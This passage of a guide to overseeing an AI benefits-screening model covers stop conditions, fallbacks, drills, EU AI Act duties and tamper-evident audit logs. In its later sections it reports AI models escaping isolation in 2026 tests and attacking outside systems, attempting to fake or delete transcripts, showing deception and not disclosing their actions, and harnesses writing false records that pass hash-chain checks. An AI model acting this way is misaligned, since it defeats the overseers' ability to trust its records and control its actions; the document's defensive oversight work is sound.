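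Other faults need different limits. If the errors are concentrated in one group, the agency can send that group's claims straight to caseworkers. If the errors began with an update, the agency can return to the previous version, as long as the supplier has kept that version running. Full suspension is appropriate when the model clears many claims it shouldn't, when someone has tampered with it, or when nobody can work out what is wrong.

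The finished stop condition might read:

> Every week, caseworkers reassess 200 randomly chosen claims without seeing the model's flags. If the model flagged nine or more sound claims in that sample, the duty manager must end all payment holds within two hours. Caseworkers then check flagged claims after payment, for at most four weeks. The head of claims and the independent reviewer may jointly restore the holds once they have recorded the cause and a new sample of 200 contains no more than five sound claims that the model flagged.

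The limit for restarting is lower than the limit for stopping because an unrepaired model could pass a weak test by luck. If the error rate were still 6%, a sample would contain fewer than nine errors about 15% of the time, but five or fewer less than 2% of the time. A properly repaired model would pass the stricter test on its first attempt about 79% of the time.

### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

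The EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight is in Article 14. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

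- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

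For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

Article 14 concerns what the product makes possible. It sets no error threshold, time limit or rule about restarting, so the deployer has to supply those. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A duty manager who can press the stop button but expects a reprimand for doing so arguably lacks both authority and support.

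Article 26 also contains a stop condition. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk as the Act defines it, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The article requires suspending "the use of that system", so, read literally, the agency couldn't comply by ending only the payment holds. The agency should ask its lawyers before launch which results would trigger this requirement, because the duty manager can't settle that in two hours.

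The safe state for the benefits model is one in which payments continue by another route, which is the fallback. A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still, but if this model halts with 10,000 claims in its queue, those claimants don't get paid.

### Working out a fallback

The agency's 30 caseworkers can each decide about 100 ordinary claims a week if they put everything else aside, or about 3,000 in total. Since 10,000 claims arrive every week, the backlog grows by about 7,000 a week when the model is off.

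How long the agency can tolerate this depends on how long it is willing to let a claimant wait. Suppose the limit is 21 days and caseworkers take the oldest claims first. After an outage of $T$ days, they have decided the claims that arrived in the first 30% of the period, so the oldest remaining claim has waited $0.7T$ days. More generally, if staff can decide $c$ claims a week, $a$ claims arrive and $W$ is the longest acceptable wait, the longest tolerable outage is:

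$$T = \frac{W}{1 - c/a}$$

| Caseworkers | Claims decided a week | Weekly growth of the backlog | Longest outage with a 21-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30 days |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 42 days |
| 70 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0 | No limit |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the model clears the whole backlog when it returns. After 30 days the backlog would be 30,000 claims, and the model would flag about 3,000 of them, three times the usual weekly number. Those households would wait well beyond 21 days. The agency should therefore ask for extra staff long before day 30, and the record should name the departments that will lend them. Setting up accounts on the claims system for twenty borrowed caseworkers can take longer than the outage lasts.

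Priority rules protect the people whom a delay hurts most, though they don't reduce the backlog. Suppose 1,500 claims a week come from households with an eviction notice or no income, and caseworkers decide those first. They can then decide only 1,500 of the other 8,500, so the longest tolerable outage for everyone else falls from 30 days to about 25. The rule should rely on answers already on the claim form, because reading every claim to find the urgent ones would use up much of the time staff were trying to save.

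The agency could also pay some claims without checking them, such as those from people who received the same benefit at the same address last year. If this covered 5,000 claims a week, the backlog would grow by only 2,000 a week and the agency could manage for about 52 days. About 10% of all claims have a problem, so at that rate the agency would pay about 500 problem claims a week, compared with the 200 the model clears by mistake. The true figure would probably be lower, since the agency has checked these people before. The head of claims should approve the rule in advance, because nobody will want to authorise unchecked payments during an outage.

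All of this assumes that caseworkers can still decide 100 ordinary claims a week, which may not be true. With the model on, they see only flagged claims, 83% of which have a problem, but during an outage only about 10% of their claims will. After two years of looking for problems, a caseworker may be slow to accept that most claims are fine, and newer staff may never have decided an ordinary one. If speed falls to 70 claims each, the backlog grows by 7,900 a week and the limit falls from 30 days to about 27. The formula doesn't account for worse decisions, which would do more damage than slower ones.

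The weekly recheck can help with this. If the agency shares the 200 claims among all 30 caseworkers instead of giving them to two specialists, each decides about seven a week, nearly all of them ordinary. The agency can use a drill to find out whether that is enough practice.

### Restarting in stages and stopping before release

A system can be restarted in stages. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, to strengthen isolation, network controls, monitoring and alignment training. It then continued smaller work under stricter controls and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. The benefits agency could also restart in stages, first letting the model clear claims again, then restoring payment holds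 at one regional office, and then restoring them everywhere.

A model is easier to stop before anyone depends on it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's own standards in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation and on how it told users about its work, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception than its predecessor and didn't always disclose its actions accurately. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model also tended not to check back for further directions.

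This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's internal standards can block a release, since the company gave up a flagship product weeks before its planned launch. Jain's statement lists the areas where the model failed but includes no scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a limit OpenAI had fixed in advance or managers made a judgement after seeing the results. A fixed limit would be more reassuring, because managers can judge the next model more leniently if a competitor is ahead.

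The agency can apply the same kind of test to every new version from its supplier. It already has error rates for the current version, so it could refuse any update that wrongly flags more claims on the same test set. Refusing causes little disruption while the old version still works, so the contract should let the agency keep that version for a few months.

### Updates that invalidate the record

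OMB requires a reassessment after a "significant modification", not after every update. It defines the term as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters the AI's impact, "rendering prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading" to users, overseers or the people affected. The change can be in functionality, underlying structure or performance. A significant change to the context, scope or intended purpose also counts.

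The definition depends on the effect of a change, not its size. If the supplier rewrites half the code to make the product faster and every claim gets the same score as before, the old error rates still hold. A manager can lower the cut-off in a few seconds, but the agency then has to recalculate its error rates, staffing and stop condition. A new law on eligibility could invalidate most of the record without anyone touching the model, because some answers that used to be right would now be wrong.

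"Meaningfully" is open to interpretation, so the agency should define it for its own system. It could keep a fixed set of 2,000 past claims and run the old and new versions on all of them. If 20 claims get a different result, that is 1%, or about 100 claims a week. The agency should count changed results rather than compare the number of flags, because two versions could each flag 200 claims but not the same 200. It might require new tests for each group when more than 0.5% of results change, and a dated note in the record for any smaller change.

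The EU has a related term, "substantial modification". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines it as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system counts as new and needs a new assessment if its intended purpose changes or if a change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, may affect its compliance.

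OMB's definition also covers changes in the conditions of use, which matter for the benefits model. A large cut in the number of caseworkers would count under OMB's definition, but it probably isn't a substantial modification under the EU's, because it doesn't change the AI system. A European agency that updated its record only when the supplier needed a new conformity assessment would miss many of the changes it made itself.

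### The retirement plan

A model can become unfit for use even if no single event triggers a stop condition. The plan should therefore list triggers for retirement, such as three justified suspensions in a year, the end of the supplier's support, or two annual reviews in which the model fails to deliver the benefits that justified it. Amsterdam's city government had defined two aims for Smart Check, which made it much easier to conclude that the pilot had failed. Legal deadlines can be triggers too. For example, a European agency with an older system should decide whether to upgrade or retire it well before the AI Act's exemption for such systems ends in August 2030.

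The notice period depends on what replaces the model. If the agency returns to manual decisions, it needs 70 more caseworkers, and hiring and training them might take nine months. A contract that lets the supplier withdraw the model with three months' notice would leave the agency short of staff for six months, with the backlog growing by thousands of claims a week. If the replacement is another model, its safeguards start at the lowest grade of evidence, however well the old model performed. The agency can have the new model score claims in the background for several weeks and compare its results with the old model's before any claimant depends on it. Caseworkers and the charities that advise claimants should also hear about the change in advance, since they will have to explain it.

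On the model's last day, some claims will still be in the queue and some claimants will be appealing against decisions the model influenced. The plan should assign every flagged claim to a caseworker by a fixed date. For appeals, the agency needs the score, the model version, the cut-off and the data the model used, and ideally a working copy of the model to rerun the claim. If the supplier hosts the model, the agency needs a contract that guarantees it this copy.

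Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The agency may need them for longer, because a claimant may have a year to appeal and the appeal may take another year. But the agency also receives 10,000 households' financial details every week, and keeping them longer than necessary is a risk. A sensible plan sets a separate deletion date for each kind of record. The agency might keep decision logs until the last appeal closes. It might keep test results for several years, because test results contain few personal details, and delete copies of bank statements within weeks of the final decision. The plan also has to cover the supplier's copies, including backups and any claims that the supplier used for testing.

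Finally, the agency has to find everything else that depends on the model. The finance team may use the weekly number of flags to forecast spending, and another department may have started copying the scores. Access records show which accounts and programs have read the scores in the past few months. Turning off the feed for a day, with warning, will usually reveal the rest. The agency should also remove old flags from caseworkers' screens and keep them only in the archive, because a flag that stays on a claimant's file could influence a decision years after the model is retired.

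## Testing fallbacks and stop conditions by drill

The benefits agency now has a stop condition and a fallback, but nobody has used either. A drill is a rehearsal in which staff use a safeguard under realistic conditions and measure the result. The agency could use one to check, for example, whether the duty manager can end the payment holds within two hours and whether 30 caseworkers can decide 3,000 ordinary claims a week.

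### Discussions, technical tests and full rehearsals

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes exercises, which rehearse a plan, from tests, which measure whether systems work. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an emergency. In a functional exercise, they carry out their duties in a simulated environment. A test has measurable results and takes place in conditions as close to normal operations as possible, preferably on the systems the organisation uses every day.

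The benefits agency could hold a discussion, run a technical test, and carry out a full rehearsal with its ordinary staff and a real queue. The rehearsal is closest to what the guide calls a comprehensive test.

| Drill | What the agency does | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Managers and caseworkers talk through a Friday when the weekly sample contains 12 wrong flags | Gaps in the plan, such as two managers who each expect the other to act | Whether anything works or how long it takes |
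| Technical test | Engineers end the payment holds, switch the model off and restore the previous version | Whether the switches work and how fast | Whether anyone would notice a fault or decide to use the switches |
| Full rehearsal | Ordinary staff deal with a planted fault in the live queue | How long the whole response takes and how many claims wait | How staff would cope with other faults, or with an outage that lasts weeks |

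A discussion takes between two and eight hours and puts no claimant at risk. Grance and colleagues recommend a short scenario, because participants given a long one tend to argue about its details. A discussion is also the easiest way to discover that a safeguard is missing, since engineers can't test one that doesn't exist.

The guide's usual order is training, then exercises, then tests. That order makes sense here too, because training or an exercise can show that the duty manager has never read the procedure without disrupting a live payment run.

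The agency can combine some technical tests with routine work, which the guide describes as more efficient and less disruptive. On the day engineers install version 4.3, they could restore version 4.2, run the agency's fixed set of 2,000 past claims, and check that every result matches the old one before reinstalling 4.3. If any results differ, the restored version isn't the one the agency tested.

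### A drill for the benefits model

The rehearsal below imitates the faulty update that raises the wrong-flag rate from 2% to 6%.

1. The test team writes down what should happen: the weekly sample reaches nine wrong flags by noon on Friday, the duty manager ends the payment holds within two hours, and the held claims join that afternoon's payment run.
2. On Monday, the team puts 12 fictitious sound claims, each with a wrong flag, among the 200 in the weekly sample. With 12, the sample still reaches nine if caseworkers misjudge three of them.
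3. The team limits the stop switch to one day's flags at a regional office that handles a tenth of all claims. This affects about 20 real claims.
4. Observers record the times of detection, decision, suspension and restored service, but don't help. Nobody who designed the drill takes part in it.
5. The team removes the fictitious claims, turns the holds back on, and counts the real claims that the drill affected.
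6. Everyone involved meets the same day to list the defects, and each repair gets an owner and a date.
7. The agency repeats the drill after the repairs, first with the same fault and later with a different one.

Suppose the first drill produces these times, which the observers check against the system's logs:

| Event | Time | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample reaches nine wrong flags | Friday 11:40 | Friday 12:00 |
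| Duty manager reads the message | Friday 12:55 | None |
| Duty manager decides to end the holds | Friday 13:05 | None |
| Holds end | Friday 14:50 | Friday 13:40 |
| Held claims join a payment run | Monday 14:30 | Friday 14:30 |

Detection worked, but the suspension came 70 minutes late. The message went only to the duty manager, who was at lunch. The manager's account also lacked permission to change the setting, and finding an engineer took most of the next two hours. The holds ended 20 minutes after Friday's payment run closed. In a real fault of this size, about 600 households wrongly flagged that week would have waited three more days for their money.

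The agency can easily fix both defects by also sending the message to the deputy and correcting the account's permissions. If the holds end within 35 minutes in the second drill, the agency should test a different fault next, perhaps one that concentrates the wrong flags among people who need an interpreter, whom the weekly sample barely covers.

The fallback needs its own drill. If the agency switches the model off for a day at the same regional office, about 200 claims arrive and three caseworkers should decide 60 of them. The other 140 wait until the model returns the next day. If the caseworkers decide only 42, each is handling 70 claims a week instead of 100, and the agency has to recalculate how long it can manage without the model. Independent staff should also recheck the decisions, since caseworkers can keep up their speed by checking less. Three people on one day are a small sample,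 and they may work faster for a day than they could for three weeks.

### Announced and unannounced drills

Grance and colleagues advise organisations to tell the people who operate the tested systems well in advance, and to warn anyone else a test might affect. This suits a first drill, when the agency wants to know whether the procedure can work at all. But a duty manager who expects a message at noon on Friday will stay at the desk, so the response will probably be faster in an announced drill than in a real fault.

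An unannounced drill gives better evidence of how staff would respond on an ordinary day. It is also riskier, because a surprised manager may take drastic action, such as shutting down the whole payment system, and a real fault could occur on the same day. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that a drill will happen within the next three months. The test director, the helpline supervisor and the head of payments would know the date, and any of them could confirm with a code phrase that an alarm was part of the drill. Until one of them gives the phrase, staff have to treat every alarm as real. Otherwise, expecting a drill could slow their response to a real fault.

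The agency should record whether each drill was announced. If the holds end in 35 minutes with notice and 95 minutes without, the agency should enter 95 minutes in the delivery record.

### The risk of drilling on a live service

A drill can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes such a case. Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In October 2011 it held a weekend disaster recovery test with test data. When trading began on Monday, one of its desks was still using that data to generate price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

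Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system involved. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow, because the firm didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The benefits agency's test data could cause similar mistakes if the agency paid a fictitious claim or left 12 planted errors in its statistics. It should mark every planted claim in a way caseworkers can't see, and account for all 12 before the next payment run. If one gets through, the agency should check its other systems for the same weakness.

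Moving a drill off the live service reduces this risk only if the drill system is actually separate from the live one and the outside world. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI models that were supposed to be cut off from the internet could reach it, and some broke into outside companies' systems. Before the benefits agency drills on a copy of its claims system, someone should submit one fictitious claim to the copy and check that no letter goes out and no payment reaches the bank.

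Grance and colleagues recommend letting any member of the test team end a live test immediately at a sign of serious disruption. They also advise against testing at peak times, which for a benefits agency include the week when most rents are due. Ending the payment holds is fairly safe to rehearse because it pays people sooner. Switching the model off makes real people wait, so caseworkers should follow the fallback's priority rules during the drill too. The agency shouldn't delay payments any further to make a drill more realistic.

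### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the agency holds ten drills and all of them succeed. If each drill has the same chance $p$ of failing, and the drills are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$ this is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

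| Successes, with no failures | Failure rate still possible | Approximation $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A safeguard that fails about one time in four could still pass ten drills in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 consecutive successes, or nearly five years of monthly drills. If one drill fails, it takes 93 drills in total.

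Even these figures are optimistic, because drills are rarely independent or fully realistic. Suppose all ten drills take place on Tuesday mornings with the same experienced duty manager, while the people who cover 40% of shifts have accounts that can't end the holds. The true failure rate is at least 40%, well above the supposed limit of 26%. Staff also get better at handling a fault they have seen before. Every repair changes what the agency is testing, so strictly speaking the count should restart after each one.

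The agency can more often test the parts of the response that take little time to test. Sending a test message to the duty phone takes two minutes, so the agency could send one at a random hour every day and have 59 results in two months. But a response that depends on four such parts, each with a failure rate of 5%, would still fail nearly a fifth of the time if the parts failed independently.

A few drills are still worth holding because common defects show up quickly. If the duty manager's account lacks the permissions needed to end the holds, the problem will appear the first time the manager tries. A defect that affects half of all attempts has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in three drills, whereas one that affects 1 attempt in 20 has a 14% chance. The times are also useful, because ten suspensions that each took about 35 minutes are more reassuring than ten that took 115,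 although all 20 meet the two-hour limit.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Real failures are unplanned tests, more realistic than any drill. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading. The firm had been installing new code on eight servers, but a technician missed one and no second person checked the installation.

The new code reused a software switch that had activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter the function used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. So when orders with the switch turned on reached the eighth server, that server kept sending new orders to the market. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

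The SEC order contains enough detail to go through the stages of a drill:

- **Detection:** Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages.
- **Decision:** Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.
- **Suspension:** The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it.
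- **Restoration:** Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the losses worse.

The restoration error matters to any agency that plans to return to an earlier version. Suppose version 4.3 of the benefits model scores claims from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, and the agency changes its cut-off from 0.70 to 70. If engineers then restore version 4.2 in a hurry and leave the cut-off at 70, no score can reach it, and the model clears all 10,000 claims a week. A technical test that restored the model but not its settings would miss this error.

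Knight had reviewed its safeguards, but the review mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. The chief executive had also signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply with the SEC's market access rule. The SEC held that this was not the same as certifying that the firm's controls complied. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), it was the first enforcement action under that rule.

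### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A fallback also has to work when the model becomes unavailable for reasons unrelated to its performance. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off all users of both models because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. A set of US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

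Customers had almost no warning. IsDown, which tracks status pages, lists the public notice of the suspension at 00:50 UTC, apparently about three and a half hours after the directive arrived.

There is little public evidence of how dependent users coped. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the consultancy Gartner judged the immediate impact limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. It advised companies to choose a replacement for each task based on the task's risk instead of accepting the vendor's default, and to expect people to take back some work.

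*Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night* gives the most detailed account of a drill prompted by the news. The next morning, its author, a developer named Kondratiuk, ran an important daily workflow, which breaks specifications into engineering tasks, on another vendor's model. The instructions that suited the usual model produced vague output on the replacement, and rewriting them took 20 minutes. More seriously, one step that should have fetched current data did nothing and gave no error. The output looked plausible but relied on old data, and Kondratiuk noticed only because he was looking for faults. This is one person's experience with one workflow, but a discussion, or a test that checks only whether the replacement responds, could easily miss such a defect. The benefits agency could look for it with its fixed set of past claims.

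The replacement can also fail. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, an obvious substitute for Fable 5, had elevated errors for 42 minutes on 17 June. The company posted its first notice nine minutes after the errors began. Users who had switched from Fable 5 may have added to the load, but Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a similar 43-minute episode on 6 June, before the withdrawal.

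If the benefits agency's product had depended on Fable 5 and had no replacement, 19 days without access would have left about 19,000 claims waiting, the oldest for about 13 days, which is within the agency's 21-day limit. But nobody knew on 12 June when access would return, so the head of claims would have had to decide in the first few days whether to borrow staff from other departments. The head of claims could rehearse that decision in a discussion exercise that starts at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and doesn't reveal when access will return.

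## Keeping audit logs that can be checked

Observers timed each step of the benefits agency's drill and compared their notes with the system's logs. Nobody observes an ordinary claim, so when a claimant disputes a decision months later, the agency usually has to reconstruct the decision from the audit log, the record the system makes automatically as it runs.

### The log of one refused claim

Suppose the agency refuses a tenant's claim because there is no proof of tenancy, and the tenant insists that she uploaded her tenancy agreement. A good log would contain six kinds of entry about the claim.

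| What the log records | Entry for this claim | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Form answers and two uploaded files, received Monday 09:12 | Whether the agreement arrived before the decision |
| Model and settings | Version 4.2, cut-off 0.70 | Whether rerunning the claim today repeats what the model did then |
| Output | Score 0.82, flagged, reason "tenancy unconfirmed" | Whether the model held the payment or something else did |
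| What the caseworker saw | The flag, its reason and one of the two files; the viewer failed to open the other | Whether the caseworker ignored the agreement or never had it on screen |
| Action and reason | Caseworker 17 had the papers open for 50 seconds and refused the claim on Thursday 15:40, reason "see file" | Who decided, and whether they looked at the papers |
| Later changes | On Friday 10:05 a team leader changed the reason to "no proof of tenancy" | Whether the stated reason existed when the caseworker decided |

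With all six, the agency can see that the agreement arrived on time and that the file viewer was at fault. It can also search the log for other claims with the same viewer failure. Without the fourth entry, it would probably blame the caseworker. That entry is easy to leave out, because the supplier's software logs the model and the agency's claims system logs the decision, but perhaps neither logs what the screen showed.

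A log should also contain both each request and its result. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026), an experiment with AI agents, the test software at first ignored misspelled field names, so an agent could ask for a filtered list and receive the whole database. From the requests alone, the filter would have appeared to work.

Similarly, an entry that records a refusal doesn't show that the claimant received a letter. In *AIREP*, Abak (2026) proposes a format that keeps separate records for a decision, the resulting instruction, the action taken and the effect observed. The benefits agency could do the same by logging the refusal, the order to print a letter, the printing and any returned post. These records matter to the tenant if her time to appeal runs from the date of the letter.

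### What EU law and the draft standards require

The EU AI Act requires much less detail. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, it prescribes neither a format nor specific fields, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out.

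Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months may be too short for a late appeal.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is supposed to supply more detail. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists the possible parts of a log entry: the time, source, type of event, content and severity. It gives a user overriding the system as one example of an event. It also requires the technical documentation to specify, where applicable, how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. But according to a summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the information the draft requires is mostly about errors, such as error codes, retries and fallbacks.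 A wrong flag from a model that is running normally produces no error code, so an agency could log every software fault and still know little about its refusals.

The standard was still a final draft in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, gives the international text a 2026 date on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but still lists the European version as a final draft.

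A companion European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment in May 2026 and is planned for publication in May 2027. The draft interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning from its logs for an authority or the provider to verify that it operated in conformity with the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The benefits model could pass that test in the tenant's case, because it did nothing unusual. But the draft does include a helpful retention rule, which requires the provider, where harm is irreversible, to plan to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

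Neither the Act nor the drafts require all six kinds of entry, so an agency that wants to reconstruct individual decisions should write them into its supplier contract and its own software requirements.

### Append-only storage, hash chains and outside anchors

A log is weak evidence if the people whose work it records can edit it. The usual first protection is append-only storage, which lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. A correction is then added as a new entry, and the original stays in the log. But an administrator with access to the underlying files may still be able to alter the entries.

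A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from some data, and in a chain each fingerprint also depends on the one before it. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A toy formula, which would be easy to fool, is enough to show the principle. Let $m_i$ be the number in entry $i$ and $H_i$ its fingerprint:

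$$H_i = (31 \times H_{i-1} + m_i) \bmod 997$$

Here "mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from an agreed number, $H_0 = 1$. Suppose the caseworker on another claim had the papers open for only 4 seconds, and someone later changes the logged time to 240.

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores the claim 0.82 | 82 | 113 | 113 |
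| Caseworker has the papers open for 4 seconds | 4, later 240 | 516 | 752 |
| Caseworker refuses the claim (code 2) | 2 | 46 | 383 |

If the culprit changes only the second entry, its stored fingerprint of 516 no longer matches its content. But an administrator who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the last two fingerprints, which makes the chain consistent again.

To prevent this, the agency can anchor the chain by giving its latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor or a public timestamping service. If an auditor received 46 on the evening of the refusal, a log that now ends in 383 must have changed. The agency should also send the number of entries. If someone deletes the refusal, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain, but the auditor can see from the count that one is missing. Abak's format includes the chain's length in the outsider's signed statement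 for this purpose.

In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes anchoring AI agents' records in a blockchain, but accepts that timestamping services and other outside registers could do the same job. The paper describes a design and reports no trial of it. The proposal was partly motivated by the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts, so it is sensible to keep the evidence where the agents can't reach it.

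Anchoring proves that an entry existed in its present form by the time the outsider received the fingerprint. With a daily anchor, someone can edit an entry before that day's fingerprint is sent and leave no trace. Anchoring also doesn't prove that the log is complete or that an entry was true when the system wrote it. Brömme notes that compromised software could suppress the real event and anchor a harmless substitute. An honest mistake can also produce a misleading entry. If the claims system starts its timer when a caseworker clicks on the papers, and keeps counting while the viewer shows an error message, the chain will preserve a misleading entry of "50 seconds".

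### Records that AI agents write about themselves

The problem is greater for AI agents, which choose their own steps. An agent runs inside a harness, which is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. The harness usually writes the record too. The benefits agency would face this greater problem if its supplier replaced the scoring model with an agent that reads claimants' papers and drafts refusals.

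*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks in September 2026 to see whether any keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. None does. Three keep only an append-only log that the software writes itself, and the other 13 don't keep even that. A language model read the source code and had to quote the file and line for each verdict. A second vendor's model also found none and agreed on 15 of the 16 detailed verdicts. People checked a sample of other verdicts from the same audit, but not this one, so the finding rests on two models' readings, though readers can look up the quoted lines.

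To test what a hash chain adds, Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and recorded an invented sentence in the other 14. The chain still verified in all 28. They also found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left gaps without being made to. In 19 of 28 runs, it rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, though nothing in those records looked wrong.

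Careful reading helped only a little. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and checked that the changes weren't obvious. The AI reader that was best at telling altered records from untouched ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%.

A second record worked much better. The researchers placed a separate program between the harness and the outside world, where it logged every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They checked each record against the other. With all the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. On an earlier set, it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules named beforehand wrongly flagged 37 of 115 untouched records. The researchers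 cut this to one by adding exemptions, written partly after reading those records. An agency using this method would probably need a similar period of adjustment.

The second record also has to cover events, not only conversation. In one test, the researchers made a harness report failed software tests to the model as passes, so the message log contained the same false results. The process log still held the test program's failure code, which exposed the false results in all 11 runs that contained them.

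This research covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the researchers ran the second logger themselves. A benefits claim that passes through several departments over two weeks would be harder to follow. But the agency can easily apply the same principle to the benefits model. The supplier's software can keep its own log while the agency separately records what it sends to the software, what the software returns, and which payments leave the bank.

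### Testing the log

The agency should test its log in both directions. It could take 50 refusal letters at random from the post room's files and look for the six kinds of entry behind each one. This would reveal decisions missing from the log, which an auditor who sampled only from the log couldn't find. If all 50 letters have complete entries, up to about 6% of refusals could still lack them, by the same calculation as for a run of successful drills. The agency could then take 50 refusals from the log and look for the letters, which would reveal refusals that never reached the claimant.

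Counting takes less work and covers every claim. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims in a week and the log contains 9,930 scores. The model doesn't score claims from people with no fixed address, which explains 55 of the 70 missing scores and leaves 15 unexplained. Numbering the entries in order helps to find deletions, but it wouldn't help here if the logging program crashed before it numbered those 15. A gap in the entry times could suggest a crash, for example if there were no entries from 14:10 to 14:25 on Tuesday, when the model normally scores several claims.

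A second source can show what happened. If the supplier charges for each score and its invoice lists 9,945, the model scored the 15 claims but they are missing from the log. If the invoice lists 9,930, the claims never reached the model, and someone should check whether the claimants are still waiting. An invoice is a useful comparison because a different program produces it for a different purpose, whereas two reports that draw on the same database will agree even if the database is wrong.

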